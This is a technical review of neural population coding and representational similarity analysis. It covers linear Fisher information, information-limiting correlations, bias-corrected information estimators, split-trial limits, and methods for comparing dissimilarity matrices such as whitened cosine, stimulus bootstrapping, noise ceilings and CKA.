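Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes on average with a variance of 20, and its average changes by 2 spikes per degree. Its linear Fisher information is 4/20 = 0.2 per square degree, and its d-prime for a change of one degree is 0.45. A population of 100 such neurons with independent noise has a linear Fisher information of 20 per square degree, and reaches the same d-prime for a change of 0.1 degrees.

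If the noise is Gaussian and its covariance changes with the stimulus at the rate $\Sigma'$, the full Fisher information has a second term, $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}[(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma')^2]$. For the neuron above, whose variance rises by 10% per degree, this term adds only 0.005 to the 0.2. In other cases, the linear form can leave out far more information. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of neurons in primary visual cortex, which carry information about faces that takes elaborate nonlinear processing to extract.

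### Noise that looks like a change of the stimulus

If neurons have independent noise, each one adds information and the total grows without limit. But the signal may already be noisy when it reaches the population. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* points out that cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and must inherit its noise. If noise in the retina mimics a one-degree rotation of an edge, every cortical neuron responds as if the edge had rotated, and no decoder of the cortical responses can detect the error, however many neurons it uses.

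Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, concluded that only noise of this kind limits the information in a large population. It moves the responses along $f'$, so it adds a specific term to the noise covariance:

$$\Sigma=\Sigma_0+\varepsilon f'f'^{T}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the variance of the apparent change in the stimulus and $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of all the other noise.

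The effect on information follows from the error of a linear estimate of the stimulus. The weights $w$ must satisfy $w^{T}f'=1$, so that the estimate moves by one degree when the stimulus does. The variance of the estimate is then

$$w^{T}\Sigma w=w^{T}\Sigma_0w+\varepsilon(w^{T}f')^2=w^{T}\Sigma_0w+\varepsilon$$

A better choice of weights can lower $w^{T}\Sigma_0w$ but not $\varepsilon$. The lowest possible value of $w^{T}\Sigma_0w$ is $1/I_0$, where $I_0=f'^{T}\,\Sigma_0^{-1}f'$ is the information the population would have without the limiting noise. The variance of the best estimate is therefore $1/I=1/I_0+\varepsilon$, which gives

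$$I=\frac{I_0}{1+\varepsilon I_0}$$

As neurons are added and $I_0$ grows, $I$ levels off at $1/\varepsilon$.

Suppose each neuron contributes 0.01 per square degree to $I_0$ and the limit is 50, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.02. The table also gives the accuracy of the best linear decoder for two orientations 0.2 degrees apart, assuming Gaussian noise.

| Neurons | Information, no limiting noise | Information, with limiting noise | Accuracy, no limiting noise | Accuracy, with limiting noise |
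|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.98 | 54% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8.3 | 62% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 33.3 | 84% | 72% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 47.6 | 99.9% | 75% |

The limiting noise lowers accuracy by one percentage point with 1,000 neurons, which an experimenter would hardly notice. With 100,000 neurons, it lowers accuracy from almost perfect to 75%.

In this example, the limiting noise adds a noise correlation of only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 between two neurons whose average responses change in the same direction. Estimating the correlation of a single pair with a standard error that small would take about 25 million trials. Moreno-Bote and colleagues note that other, harmless correlations are likely to mask these, so one can infer little about the limit from the size of the measured noise correlations.

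### Why a small recording does not show the whole population

A researcher who records 1,000 of the neurons in the table and assumes that information grows in proportion to their number would predict an information value of 833 for all 100,000. The true value is 47.6, so the predicted d-prime is about four times too large.

The order of two distances can also change. Suppose that around another orientation, each neuron contributes only 0.005 but the limit is 200. The information there is lower than around the original orientation in a recording of 1,000 neurons (4.9 versus 8.3), but higher in the whole population (143 versus 47.6). The two are equal at about 6,700 neurons, so a dissimilarity matrix from a smaller recording would rank the two small changes in the wrong order for the brain area as a whole, even with perfect estimates of every distance.

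### Correcting the estimate for the recorded neurons

Estimating the information in the recorded neurons is already difficult. If the researcher puts the measured averages and covariance straight into the formula, errors in the averages and in the inverted covariance inflate the result, as they do squared Mahalanobis distances. Kanitscheider and colleagues correct for both:

$$\hat I=\frac{\Delta m^{T}S^{-1}\Delta m}{\delta\theta^2}\cdot\frac{2T-N-3}{2T-2}-\frac{2N}{T\,\delta\theta^2}$$

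Here $\Delta m$ is the difference between the measured averages, $S$ is the estimated covariance, $N$ is the number of neurons and $T$ is the number of trials per stimulus. The stimuli lie at $\theta\pm\delta\theta/2$. The *Correction* (2016) explains that the original paper omitted the factor of ½. Reading $\delta\theta$ as half the separation would make the information four times too large.

For example, with 50 neurons, 100 trials per stimulus and a true squared d-prime of 1, the uncorrected squared d-prime averages 2.69. Multiplying by 147/198 brings this to 2, and subtracting 2 × 50/100 leaves the correct value of 1. Unlike crossnobis, this correction also removes the error from inverting the covariance and uses all the trials at once, but it assumes Gaussian noise. Its variance is finite only with more than $(N+5)/2$ trials per stimulus.

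In simulations of 50 orientation-selective neurons with 250 trials per stimulus, the corrected estimate was typically within 11% of the true information. A cross-validated linear decoder was within 24% and needed 1,000 trials to match that accuracy. The decoder also underestimated the information, reaching 90% of the true value only with about 25 times as many trials as neurons. But with fewer trials than neurons, the decoder could be more accurate than the corrected estimate.

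Kanitscheider and colleagues then used recordings of 52 units in the primary visual cortex of an anesthetized macaque, with 900 trials for each of two orientations. The corrected estimate came within 10% of its final value after 50 to 150 trials, depending on the stimuli. The final value lay between the decoder's results on training data, which are too high, and on new data, which are too low. This suggests the correction works even though spike counts are not Gaussian. But it failed with few trials when the researchers counted spikes for only 50 milliseconds, a window in which none of the units fired on 19% of trials.

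### Estimating the limit by splitting the population

The corrected estimate describes only the recorded neurons. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations shows signatures of information-limiting correlations* estimates the limit for a large population by extrapolation. If $I_0$ is proportional to the number of neurons $N$, the saturation formula makes $1/I$ a linear function of $1/N$ with intercept $\varepsilon$.

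Small errors in estimating $I$ can greatly change the estimated limit. In the example with a limit of 50, $1/I$ is 0.22 for 500 neurons and 0.12 for 1,000, and a line through these points gives the correct $\varepsilon$ of 0.02. If the estimate of $I$ for 1,000 neurons is 10% too high, the intercept falls just below zero, which implies no limit. If it is 10% too low, the limit appears to be 21.

Le and Wei (2026), in *Split-trial analysis reveals the information capacity of neural population codes*, avoid the extrapolation. They divide the neurons at random into two halves, train a separate decoder on each half, and let both decoders estimate the stimulus on the same new trials. Each decoder's error is the sum of the apparent stimulus change $\delta$, which affects all neurons, and an error $\phi$ of its own. The covariance of the two errors is

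$$\mathrm{Cov}(\delta+\phi_1,\;\delta+\phi_2)=\mathrm{Var}(\delta)+\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_1,\phi_2)$$

if $\delta$ is independent of the decoders' own errors. If these errors are also independent of each other, only the variance of $\delta$ remains, and that is $\varepsilon$. The researcher repeats the calculation for many random splits and averages the results. For a choice between two stimuli, the distance of each response from the decoder's boundary takes the place of the error.

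The method recovered a limiting noise of 5 degrees in simulated populations. When neurons shared fluctuations in gain (the overall strength of their responses) but had no limiting noise, the estimates centered on zero, although noise correlations were large. In simulated choices between two stimuli with limiting d-primes of 6 and 10, the method was the only one of four that worked reliably with 500 trials per stimulus. With far fewer trials, it too underestimated the limit.

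Le and Wei applied the method to existing recordings from three brain systems:

| Recording | Neurons per session | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse head-direction cells | 100–200 | Noise of 8.2 degrees |
| Mouse visual cortex, all orientations | Over 10,000 | Noise of 0.82 degrees |
| Mouse visual cortex, orientations within 4 degrees | Over 10,000 | Noise of 0.26 degrees |
| Macaque prefrontal cortex, eye movement left or right | Up to 800 | d-prime of 10 to 13.5 |

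In the head-direction cells, which encode the direction the animal is facing, the errors of ordinary decoders were still falling at the largest population sizes, so those errors alone did not clearly show a limit. The estimate of 8.2 degrees was consistent across sessions and fits models in which noise shifts the whole pattern of activity around a ring. However, errors in tracking the animal's head would also affect both halves equally, so the method would count them as neural noise.

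In prefrontal cortex, an ordinary decoder reached a d-prime of about 7. Le and Wei's estimated limit was almost as high with 40 milliseconds of activity as with 300, so the limiting noise seems to persist through a trial. An observer with access to enough neurons would gain little from waiting longer.

The method's main weakness is its assumption that the decoders' own errors are independent. Reviewers for *eLife* pointed out that other shared noise can correlate these errors if the population is too small. They also noted that both decoders learn from the same trials, so chance fluctuations in them can distort both sets of weights in the same way. Training the decoders on separate trials would remove that problem. In its assessment, the journal rated the evidence for the method's robustness as incomplete.

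In the visual cortex data, the estimate for the narrow range of orientations fell slightly as Le and Wei included more than 5,000 neurons, and it rose from 0.26 to about 0.6 degrees when they used fewer trials. An estimate of a fixed property of the population should not depend on the number of neurons or trials, so the 0.26 degrees is probably better read as an upper bound on the limiting noise.

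Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analyzed the same narrow-range recordings from five mice and found no limit on information. They measured how the variances of the noise dimensions, and the overlap of these dimensions with $f'$, changed with the size of the sample. They extrapolated these trends to larger populations and concluded that information keeps growing, in one mouse roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. They also warn that a good fit of the saturation formula does not prove that a limit exists, because $I_0$ need not grow in proportion to the number of neurons.

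Their conclusion is also open to doubt. They sorted the trials into two groups, each covering 2 degrees of orientation, and computed the covariance within each group. Unless the analysis removes the effect of orientation within a group, that variation acts exactly like limiting noise with a standard deviation of 0.58 degrees, so a finding of no limit must be wrong. Moosavi and colleagues also accept that the cortex cannot hold more information about the stimulus than the retina supplies. Some limit must therefore exist, but how many neurons it takes to get near it is unknown. Until this is known, a distance between similar stimuli is best reported with the number of neurons used to compute it.

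### Sensitivity to changes in natural scenes

An image can change in as many ways as it has pixels, so a single number is not enough to describe sensitivity to it. The Fisher information matrix covers all these changes. If $D$ is the matrix of slopes of every neuron's average response with respect to every pixel, the linear form is

$$I(x)=D^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}D$$

and a small change $v$ of image $x$ has a squared d-prime of $v^{T}I(x)\,v$. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the change that is easiest to detect for its size.

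Ding, Lee and colleagues (2023) computed this matrix for salamander retinal ganglion cells in *Information Geometry of the Retinal Representation Manifold*. No experiment could measure the slopes for every pixel, so they fitted a three-layer neural network to the cells' responses to jittering natural images. They added noise to the image and to each layer, and adjusted its strength until the model reproduced the real cells' variability and noise correlations. The model's predicted firing rates correlated with the measured rates at 0.7 to 0.8.

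The easiest change to detect varied greatly from image to image. It was usually confined to a small region, and sometimes fell on the most prominent feature of the scene. It also tended to alter the responses of cells that were already active, because a cell was most sensitive at intermediate firing rates. Single cells became less sensitive at high rates, but the population did not, because other cells compensated.

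The responses to the most detectable changes often lay along the directions with the most noise. When Ding and colleagues removed the noise correlations from the model's responses, discriminability rose at every population size. They conclude that noise correlations in the retina limit information about natural scenes, because noise that arises early passes through the same network as the signal.

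This is weaker evidence about real retinas than it may seem, because the model is designed to send its noise through the same network as the signal. Ding and colleagues report that the result held even when the model fitted the measured correlations poorly, and they say it may hold for any feedforward network with noise in its early layers. They also left out the directions with the least noise, which held 10 to 15% of the variance, because the signal there was close to zero too. But information depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so these directions could still contribute information. The finding that correlations reduce information also does not show that information levels off in a large population.

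### Equal sensitivity, different distances

Fisher information does not determine the distances between stimuli that are far apart. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain this with the curve that the average response traces out as the stimulus changes. With isotropic noise of unit variance, Fisher information is the squared speed at which the response moves along this curve, which does not depend on where the curve bends.

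Suppose the curve is 12 noise standard deviations long and the response moves along it at a constant speed. If the curve is straight, the stimuli at its two ends have a d-prime of 12. If it bends into a semicircle, their d-prime is 7.6. If it folds back on itself so that its ends are 1 standard deviation apart, the d-prime is 1 and the best decoder confuses the two stimuli on 31% of trials. Fisher information is the same at every point in all three cases.

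Real populations can differ in this way because their neurons differ in selectivity. If each neuron responds only to a narrow range of orientations, two edges 30 degrees apart may already activate separate groups of neurons, and edges 90 degrees apart are then no further apart in the response space. If each neuron responds to a broader range, the distance keeps growing as the difference in orientation increases. Kriegeskorte and Wei calculate that doubling the width of the range halves Fisher information. A broadly tuned population with twice as many neurons can therefore match a narrowly tuned one in sensitivity to small changes and still have a very different dissimilarity matrix.

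In the macaque recordings of Kanitscheider and colleagues, d-prime grew less than proportionally with the difference in orientation. Accuracy was 77% for orientations 7 degrees apart, which corresponds to a d-prime of 1.48. If d-prime had grown in proportion to the difference, it would have been 4.4 at 21 degrees, with an accuracy of 99%. Accuracy at 21 degrees was instead 92%, which corresponds to a d-prime of 2.8.

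A dissimilarity matrix of Mahalanobis distances contains the distance between each stimulus and its neighbors. If the stimuli are closely spaced, the squared distance between two neighbors divided by their squared spacing is approximately the linear Fisher information.

### Image distortions that separate deep networks

Many artificial networks trained to recognize objects match brain data about equally well on standard similarity measures, which usually compare responses to very different images. In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) looked for differences in how such networks respond to very small image changes. The networks have no noise of their own, so the researchers assumed independent Gaussian noise of equal variance in every unit, which reduces the Fisher matrix to $D^{T}D$.

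A network's sensitivity to a small distortion $\epsilon$ of an image is $s(\epsilon)=\sqrt{\epsilon^{T}I\,\epsilon}$. For a given image, Feather and colleagues search for two distortions, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$, that maximize the variance of

$$\ln\frac{s(\epsilon_1)}{s(\epsilon_2)}$$

across the networks. They call these the principal distortions. If one network is four times as sensitive to $\epsilon_1$ as to $\epsilon_2$ and another is four times less sensitive to it, their values are 1.39 and −1.39. Multiplying all of a network's activations by a constant has no effect, because the constant cancels in the ratio. The method needs only two distortions per image however many networks it compares, which makes it practical to show the distorted images to people and find out which network's sensitivities are closest to theirs.

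Feather and colleagues compared several layers of two networks, AlexNet and ResNet50. AlexNet was more sensitive to distortions in textured, high-contrast parts of the image, while ResNet50 was more sensitive to distortions in smooth parts such as plain backgrounds. The pattern was consistent across 100 images and recurred in six newly trained copies of the networks, so it does not depend on one training run.

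They then tested whether training could change this result. Some versions of the networks had been trained on images with altered textures, which makes a network rely more on shape. The principal distortions still separated AlexNet from ResNet50, regardless of the training images. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny distortions designed to cause errors, had a much larger effect: the principal distortions now separated the networks by training method instead of architecture. Most layers of the standard networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained networks were more sensitive to smooth changes of color and to shading around edges.

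These sensitivities hold only for extremely small distortions. If a network's response curves sharply near an image, a distortion large enough for a person to see may affect it differently. Feather and colleagues judged the visibility of some distortions by eye, using simpler models of early vision, but did not measure human thresholds. Their results therefore show that the networks differ, but not which is closer to human vision.

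## Comparing two distance matrices

After estimating a dissimilarity matrix, a researcher scores how well it matches the matrix of a model or another brain. For $K$ stimuli, the researcher lists the $K(K-1)/2$ distances of each matrix in a vector and compares the two vectors.

### What the usual scores discard

With $d$ for the measured distances and $m$ for the predicted ones, the cosine similarity is

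$$\cos(d,m)=\frac{d^{T}m}{\sqrt{(d^{T}d)(m^{T}m)}}$$

Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall scale of either matrix. The Pearson correlation first subtracts the average distance from each vector, so it is also unaffected by a constant added to every distance. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, uses only the order of the distances. The table compares a set of squared distances among three stimuli (1, 2 and 4) with four altered versions of that set.

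| Altered distances | Change | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 400 | All multiplied by 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6, 7, 9 | 5 added to all | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3.5, 4 | Middle distance raised | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 4 | Two distances swapped | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.5 |

If these are squared d-primes, multiplying them by 100 makes every d-prime ten times as large. The best decoder's accuracy on the closest pair rises from 69% to almost 100%, yet the two codes count as identical under all three scores. Schütt and colleagues explain that models usually can't predict the absolute size of the distances, because the signal-to-noise ratio varies between people and recording sessions. Since the scores ignore this size, a researcher who cares about discriminability should also report the average distance.

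The cosine needs distances that average zero for identical stimuli, as crossnobis distances do. The Pearson correlation does not, but it cannot separate some models that the cosine can. Suppose two models sort the stimuli into the same categories. One predicts squared distances of 1 within categories and 2 between them, and the other predicts 1 and 5. Multiplying the first model's distances by 4 and subtracting 3 gives the second model's distances, so both have the same Pearson correlation with any data. When Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated two models that differed only in the ratio of between-category to within-category distances, the Pearson correlation identified the correct model only half of the time, and the cosine with cross-validated distances did better.

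The cosine between two distance matrices tends to be high because distances are mostly positive. Even a model that predicts the same distance for every pair has a cosine of 0.88 with the distances 1, 2 and 4. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend using such a model's cosine as the baseline instead of zero.

Models that predict categories also cause a problem for rank correlations, because they give many pairs the same distance. The standard Spearman correlation scores such ties higher than a random ordering of the same pairs. Kendall's $\tau_a$ avoids this by comparing every two distances and subtracting the number of comparisons the model orders wrongly from the number it orders correctly. The result is divided by the total number of comparisons, so ties add nothing to the score. Schütt and colleagues prefer the average Spearman correlation over all random ways of breaking the ties, which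 is much faster to compute than $\tau_a$. In their simulations, rank correlations distinguished between models at least as well as Pearson correlation and cosine similarity.

### Why errors in the distances are correlated

All of these scores treat the distances as independent measurements, but the distances from stimulus 1 to stimuli 2 and 3 both contain the error in the response to stimulus 1.

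Suppose the three stimuli evoke the same true response, and the errors $\varepsilon_1$, $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ in one channel are independent and Gaussian with variance $v$. The two distances depend on the differences $a=\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2$ and $b=\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_3$. Each difference has variance $2v$, and their covariance is $v$ because they share $\varepsilon_1$, so their correlation is 0.5. The squared distances add up $a^2$ and $b^2$ over channels. For Gaussian variables with mean zero,

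$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{Cov}(a^2,b^2)&=2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)^2=2v^2\\ \mathrm{Var}(a^2)&=2\,\mathrm{Var}(a)^2=8v^2\end{aligned}$$

and the correlation between the squared distances is $2v^2/8v^2=0.25$. The number of channels multiplies both quantities equally and cancels. Cross-validated distances have the same correlation. Distances that share no stimulus, such as 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, have uncorrelated errors.

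Unequal repeats change this value. If stimulus 1 has 2 repeats and the others have 8, its error variance is $4v$, compared with $v$ for each of the others. Differences between stimulus 1 and the other stimuli have variance $5v$ and covariance $4v$, so the squared distances have a correlation of $0.8^2=0.64$. A single poorly measured stimulus can therefore shift a whole row of the matrix. True differences between stimuli add another term to the errors, so larger distances have larger variances and covariances.

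With 40 stimuli there are 780 distances, and each shares a stimulus with 76 others. Most pairs of distances are uncorrelated, but the small correlations add up for some patterns of error. Diedrichsen and colleagues give the eigenvalues of the covariance for stimuli with equal, independent noise and no true differences:

| Pattern of error | Relative variance | With 40 stimuli | Number of such directions with 40 stimuli |
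|---|---|---|---|
| All distances rise or fall together | $K$ | 40 | 1 |
| Some stimuli move away from all others, some move closer | $K/2$ | 20 | 39 |
| All remaining patterns | 1 | 1 | 740 |

The ordinary cosine weights all these directions equally, although the average distance has 40 times the error variance of most of the others.

### Whitening the distances

Diedrichsen and colleagues propose a score called the whitened unbiased cosine similarity, which corrects for these differences in error variance:

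$$r_w=\frac{d^{T}\,V^{-1}m}{\sqrt{(d^{T}\,V^{-1}d)(m^{T}\,V^{-1}m)}}$$

Here $d$ holds cross-validated distances, and $V$ is the covariance of their errors, up to a constant. The score is the ordinary cosine after multiplying both vectors by $V^{-1/2}$. A variant, the whitened Pearson correlation, subtracts the average distances first.

This step whitens the distances by $V$, which has one row per pair of stimuli. It changes only how much each part of the distance matrix counts in the comparison. Whitening the responses by the noise covariance $\Sigma$, which has one row per channel, expresses each distance in units of the noise. A researcher can do both, and neither replaces the other. If $\Sigma$ is the same for every stimulus up to a scale factor, noise correlations between channels only multiply $V$ by a constant, which cancels in the score. Otherwise, $V$ is an approximation.

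Whitening can change the score a lot. Suppose 40 stimuli form two categories of 20, with squared distances of 1 within categories and 2 between them. A model that predicts equal distances for all pairs has an ordinary cosine of 0.95 with these distances, because the average distance dominates both vectors. Its whitened cosine is only 0.43, because whitening weights the average distance one fortieth as much as the category structure.

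The exact covariance of the errors depends on the unknown true distances. Estimating it requires inverting a very large matrix repeatedly, so Diedrichsen and colleagues use the covariance that would apply if all true distances were zero. They tested this shortcut by simulating fMRI data for three published designs, with 5 finger movements, 31 finger movements and more than 90 images, and counting how often each score selected the model that had generated the data. Pattern component modeling provided the upper limit on accuracy, because the simulated data met all of its assumptions.

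The Pearson correlation and cosine fell clearly short of this limit, while their whitened versions were often close to it. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte had earlier found that ignoring the covariance led to 3 to 12% fewer correct choices than the optimal test. The benefit of whitening grew with the number of stimuli. When Diedrichsen and colleagues relabeled the same data from 5 conditions with 32 repeats to 40 conditions with 4 repeats, whitening helped more, although the optimal method's accuracy stayed about the same. When noise was strongly correlated between voxels, the whitened Pearson correlation did slightly better than pattern component modeling (64.3% versus 62.4%), which wrongly assumed that voxels were independent.

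In Schütt and colleagues' tests on recordings from mouse visual cortex, whitened scores were better on average at identifying which of six areas the data came from, but ordinary scores did slightly better for some areas. These results do not fully support Diedrichsen and colleagues' conclusion that whitening the distances never makes the choice of model worse. The discrepancy may arise because $V$ describes only measurement noise, whereas the tests also varied the mice and the images. Whitening is still a sensible default, especially with many stimuli.

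### Generalizing to new subjects and new stimuli

Suppose one model scores higher than another in most subjects. A t-test on the differences between their scores shows whether the result should hold for new subjects who see the same stimuli, but not whether it would hold for other stimuli, which researchers usually want to know about a model of vision.

Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well on a set of 1,000 stimuli, then ran experiments with a random selection of those stimuli. Tests that treated only the subjects as a random sample often indicated that one model was better, and the false-positive rate reached 60% with 40 subjects. Adding subjects made the problem worse because any small selection of stimuli favors one of the models by chance, and more subjects make the test more sensitive to that advantage.

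The remedy is to bootstrap the stimuli as well. The researcher randomly draws a sample of the original size from the experiment's stimuli, with replacement, and recomputes the scores. The variation of the scores over many such samples estimates how much they would change with new stimuli. A stimulus drawn twice has a distance of zero to its copy, which every model would predict correctly, so Schütt and colleagues leave these entries out.

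Resampling subjects and stimuli together overestimates the uncertainty. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of a score due to the choice of subjects, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance due to the choice of stimuli, and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance due to measurement noise and to interactions between subjects and stimuli. The table gives the approximate variance that each procedure estimates.

| Procedure | Estimated variance | Example with variances 1, 2 and 3 |
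|---|---|---|
| Resample subjects | $\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2$ | 4 |
| Resample stimuli | $\sigma_c^2+\sigma_n^2$ | 5 |
| Resample both | $\sigma_s^2+\sigma_c^2+3\sigma_n^2$ | 12 |
| Correct value | $\sigma_s^2+\sigma_c^2+\sigma_n^2$ | 6 |

Resampling both factors together counts the noise three times. Doubling the sum of the two single-factor variance estimates and subtracting the two-factor estimate gives the correct value, 2 × (4 + 5) − 12 = 6. Schütt and colleagues also keep the result between the larger single-factor estimate and the uncorrected two-factor estimate, which prevents negative variances.

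They checked the correction on fMRI-like data generated from layers of the AlexNet network. The estimated variances were accurate with at least about 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. A wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3% of simulations. In mouse visual cortex data from calcium imaging, which records neural activity through fluorescence, the corrected estimate was also accurate with 40 or more stimuli and slightly too large with fewer. The fMRI data they used came from only five people, so they could test resampling of stimuli but not of subjects.

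Resampling subjects underestimates the variance when there are fewer than 20 subjects, and false-positive rates rose to 7–12% for tests at the 5% level. An ordinary t-test across subjects avoids this problem when the conclusions don't need to generalize to new stimuli. Adding subjects or stimuli helps most when the scores vary most across them. In the AlexNet simulations, the choice of images affected the scores more than the choice of subjects, so adding images improved the comparison between models slightly more than adding subjects.

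### Noise ceilings

Even the correct model will not score 1, because subjects differ and their matrices contain noise. The noise ceiling is the score expected of the correct model. Schütt and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower limit for it. For the upper limit, they find the single matrix that best fits all the subjects, so no model can score higher on average. For most scores, this matrix is the average of the subjects' matrices after normalizing each one. For the lower limit, they compute the average without one subject, compare it with that subject's matrix, and repeat this for every subject.

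Suppose each subject's matrix is the same true matrix plus independent deviations, and the matrices of any two subjects have a Pearson correlation of 0.25. The correct model then has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$ with each subject's matrix. With 10 subjects, the upper limit is 0.57, because the average includes each subject's own noise, and the lower limit is 0.43, because the average of the other nine is also noisy. With 40 subjects, the limits narrow to 0.52 and 0.48.

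A model that scores 0.45 with 10 subjects is within the range for the correct model, but so are many wrong models, and more data could still rule it out. Schütt and colleagues found that the test against the lower limit is very conservative, and in their simulations it never rejected the true model. A distortion that all subjects share also raises the ceiling. For example, if the same stimuli have fewer repeats in every subject, uncorrected distances agree better between subjects, and a model without this distortion appears incomplete.

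A score significantly above zero is much weaker evidence than a score near the ceiling. Physically similar stimuli tend to evoke similar responses in almost any system, so even very different systems usually have positively correlated matrices.

### When recorded neurons preserve the population's distances

A recording covers only a small part of a brain area. If the recorded neurons are a random sample, their average squared difference in response to two stimuli is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole population. The squared Euclidean distances are then correct on average, apart from a scale factor that doesn't affect the scores.

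The sampling error can still be large. If the differences in average response follow a bell curve across neurons, a sample of 100 neurons gives each squared distance a standard error of 14%. If only 5% of the neurons distinguish the two stimuli, the standard error is 77%, because the result depends on how many of those few neurons the sample includes. Electrodes also tend to pick up larger and more active neurons, so the sample is not random.

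A random sample preserves the ratios between squared d-primes if the noise is also independent across neurons, because squared d-prime then adds up over neurons just as squared Euclidean distance does. It does not add up when neurons share noise, and information-limiting noise can even reverse the order of two d-primes between a sample of 1,000 neurons and the whole population, as in the earlier example with two orientations. Good sampling therefore preserves the arrangement of the average responses, but may not preserve how well the brain area can tell the stimuli apart.

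### Voxels and the correlation distance

Suppose each voxel takes a weighted sum of many neurons' responses, with independent random weights of mean $\bar w$ and variance $\sigma_w^2$. Schütt and colleagues derive the squared distance to be expected per voxel. If the average response of neuron $p$ differs by $\Delta\mu_p$ between two stimuli, it is

$$\sigma_w^2\sum_p\Delta\mu_p^2+\bar w^2\Big(\sum_p\Delta\mu_p\Big)^2$$

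The first term is proportional to the squared distance in the neural population. The second depends only on the change in total activity. It is zero only if the weights average to zero or the total activity is the same for both stimuli. Blood flow reflects activity with positive weights, so fMRI exaggerates differences in total activity.

For example, suppose 100 neurons have weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. One stimulus raises every neuron's response by 0.2 over a baseline stimulus. Another raises half of the responses by 0.2 and lowers the other half by 0.2. Both stimuli are 2 units from the baseline in the neural population. In the voxels, their expected squared distances from the baseline are 100.3 and 0.33, a ratio of about 300.

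*When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* shows that subtracting the average across voxels from each response pattern corrects this distortion under the same assumptions. The difference between two stimuli in a single voxel is random, with mean $\bar w\sum_p\Delta\mu_p$ and variance $\sigma_w^2\sum_p\Delta\mu_p^2$. Subtracting the average removes the mean and leaves the variance, which is proportional to the neural squared distance. In the example, both stimuli then have an expected squared distance of about 0.33 per voxel.

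This may explain why the correlation distance often works well in fMRI, since it too removes the average of each pattern. However, it also scales each pattern to the same length, which discards the strength of the response. It can therefore give a larger distance to a pair of patterns that is harder to decode. Suppose the noise has unit variance in every channel. Two uncorrelated patterns that are each 0.1 units long have a correlation distance of 1, although the best decoder is right on only 53% of trials. Two patterns that are each 10 units long and have a correlation of 0.9 have a correlation distance of only 0.1, although their d-prime is 4.47 and the best decoder is right on 99% of trials.

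Measurement noise makes weak responses look even more distinct. If two stimuli evoke the same pattern, with a length of 1 unit across 100 channels, the averages over 8 repeats have an expected correlation of only about 0.07 and a correlation distance of about 0.93. Euclidean or Mahalanobis distance, computed after subtracting each pattern's mean across channels, ignores differences in mean response as correlation distance does, but doesn't rescale the patterns.

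The exact correction assumes independent weights. The preprint's reviewers for *eLife* object that real voxels have spatially structured responses, because fMRI has limited resolution and blood vessels spread the signal. They also warn that a stimulus may raise activity across the whole population, for instance through arousal, and that subtracting the average may then remove a real effect. The derivation also leaves out noise, which can easily hide a difference that averaging within voxels has shrunk. Comparing results with and without the subtraction would show how much they depend on total activity.

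A more general solution is to include the measurement in the model. Schütt and colleagues simulated voxels that averaged AlexNet units over nearby image locations and over the visual features that the units detect. They compared the voxels' matrix with those of the network's layers. Analyses that ignored either kind of averaging systematically selected the wrong layer. One of these analyses could adjust the size of the averaged region but kept the features separate. Analyses that allowed for both kinds of averaging gave the correct layer the highest average score. Because the details of the averaging are usually unknown, the model may need adjustable parameters, such as the size of the averaged region. Such models can overfit, so Schütt and colleagues fit them on some subjects and stimuli and score them on others.

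### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a related score that is popular for comparing artificial networks. It starts from similarities instead of distances. For its linear version, the researcher subtracts each channel's average across stimuli and then calculates the inner product between the responses to every pair of stimuli. This gives a matrix $G$ for each system, and

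$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}G^{X}_{ij}G^{Y}_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}(G^{X}_{ij})^2\,\sum_{ij}(G^{Y}_{ij})^2}}$$

Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that linear CKA is identical to the whitened cosine between uncorrected squared distances when the noise is equal and independent across stimuli. In the example with two categories of 20 stimuli, CKA with the equal-distance model is also 0.43. The two measures are identical because a squared distance is a combination of inner products, $G_{ii}+G_{jj}-2G_{ij}$. Two distances that involve stimulus 1 both contain $G_{11}$, so their errors are correlated. Inner products computed before centering have uncorrelated errors if the stimuli evoke no response, so they need no whitening.

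Plain CKA, however, does not correct for noise, which inflates the diagonal of $G$ much as it inflates squared distances. The whitened unbiased cosine removes this bias by multiplying responses from different runs.

### Centered kernel distance

In *Centered Kernel Distance*, Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) study how sampling both neurons and stimuli affects such comparisons. Their measure, the centered kernel distance, uses the squared difference between the two systems' similarity matrices instead of a normalized product. The squared distance equals the average squared signal covariance between pairs of neurons in the first system, plus the same average for the second, minus twice the average for pairs with one neuron from each system.

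Unlike CKA, the centered kernel distance depends on the overall scale of the responses, which Xiong and colleagues acknowledge may be undesirable. In return, it has an unbiased estimator, which they prove CKA does not. The estimator leaves out every product of a neuron or a stimulus with itself. For random samples of $M$ stimuli and $N_X$ and $N_Y$ neurons, its variance is at most proportional to

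$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\epsilon+\epsilon^2,\qquad \epsilon=\frac1M+\frac1{N_X}+\frac1{N_Y}$$

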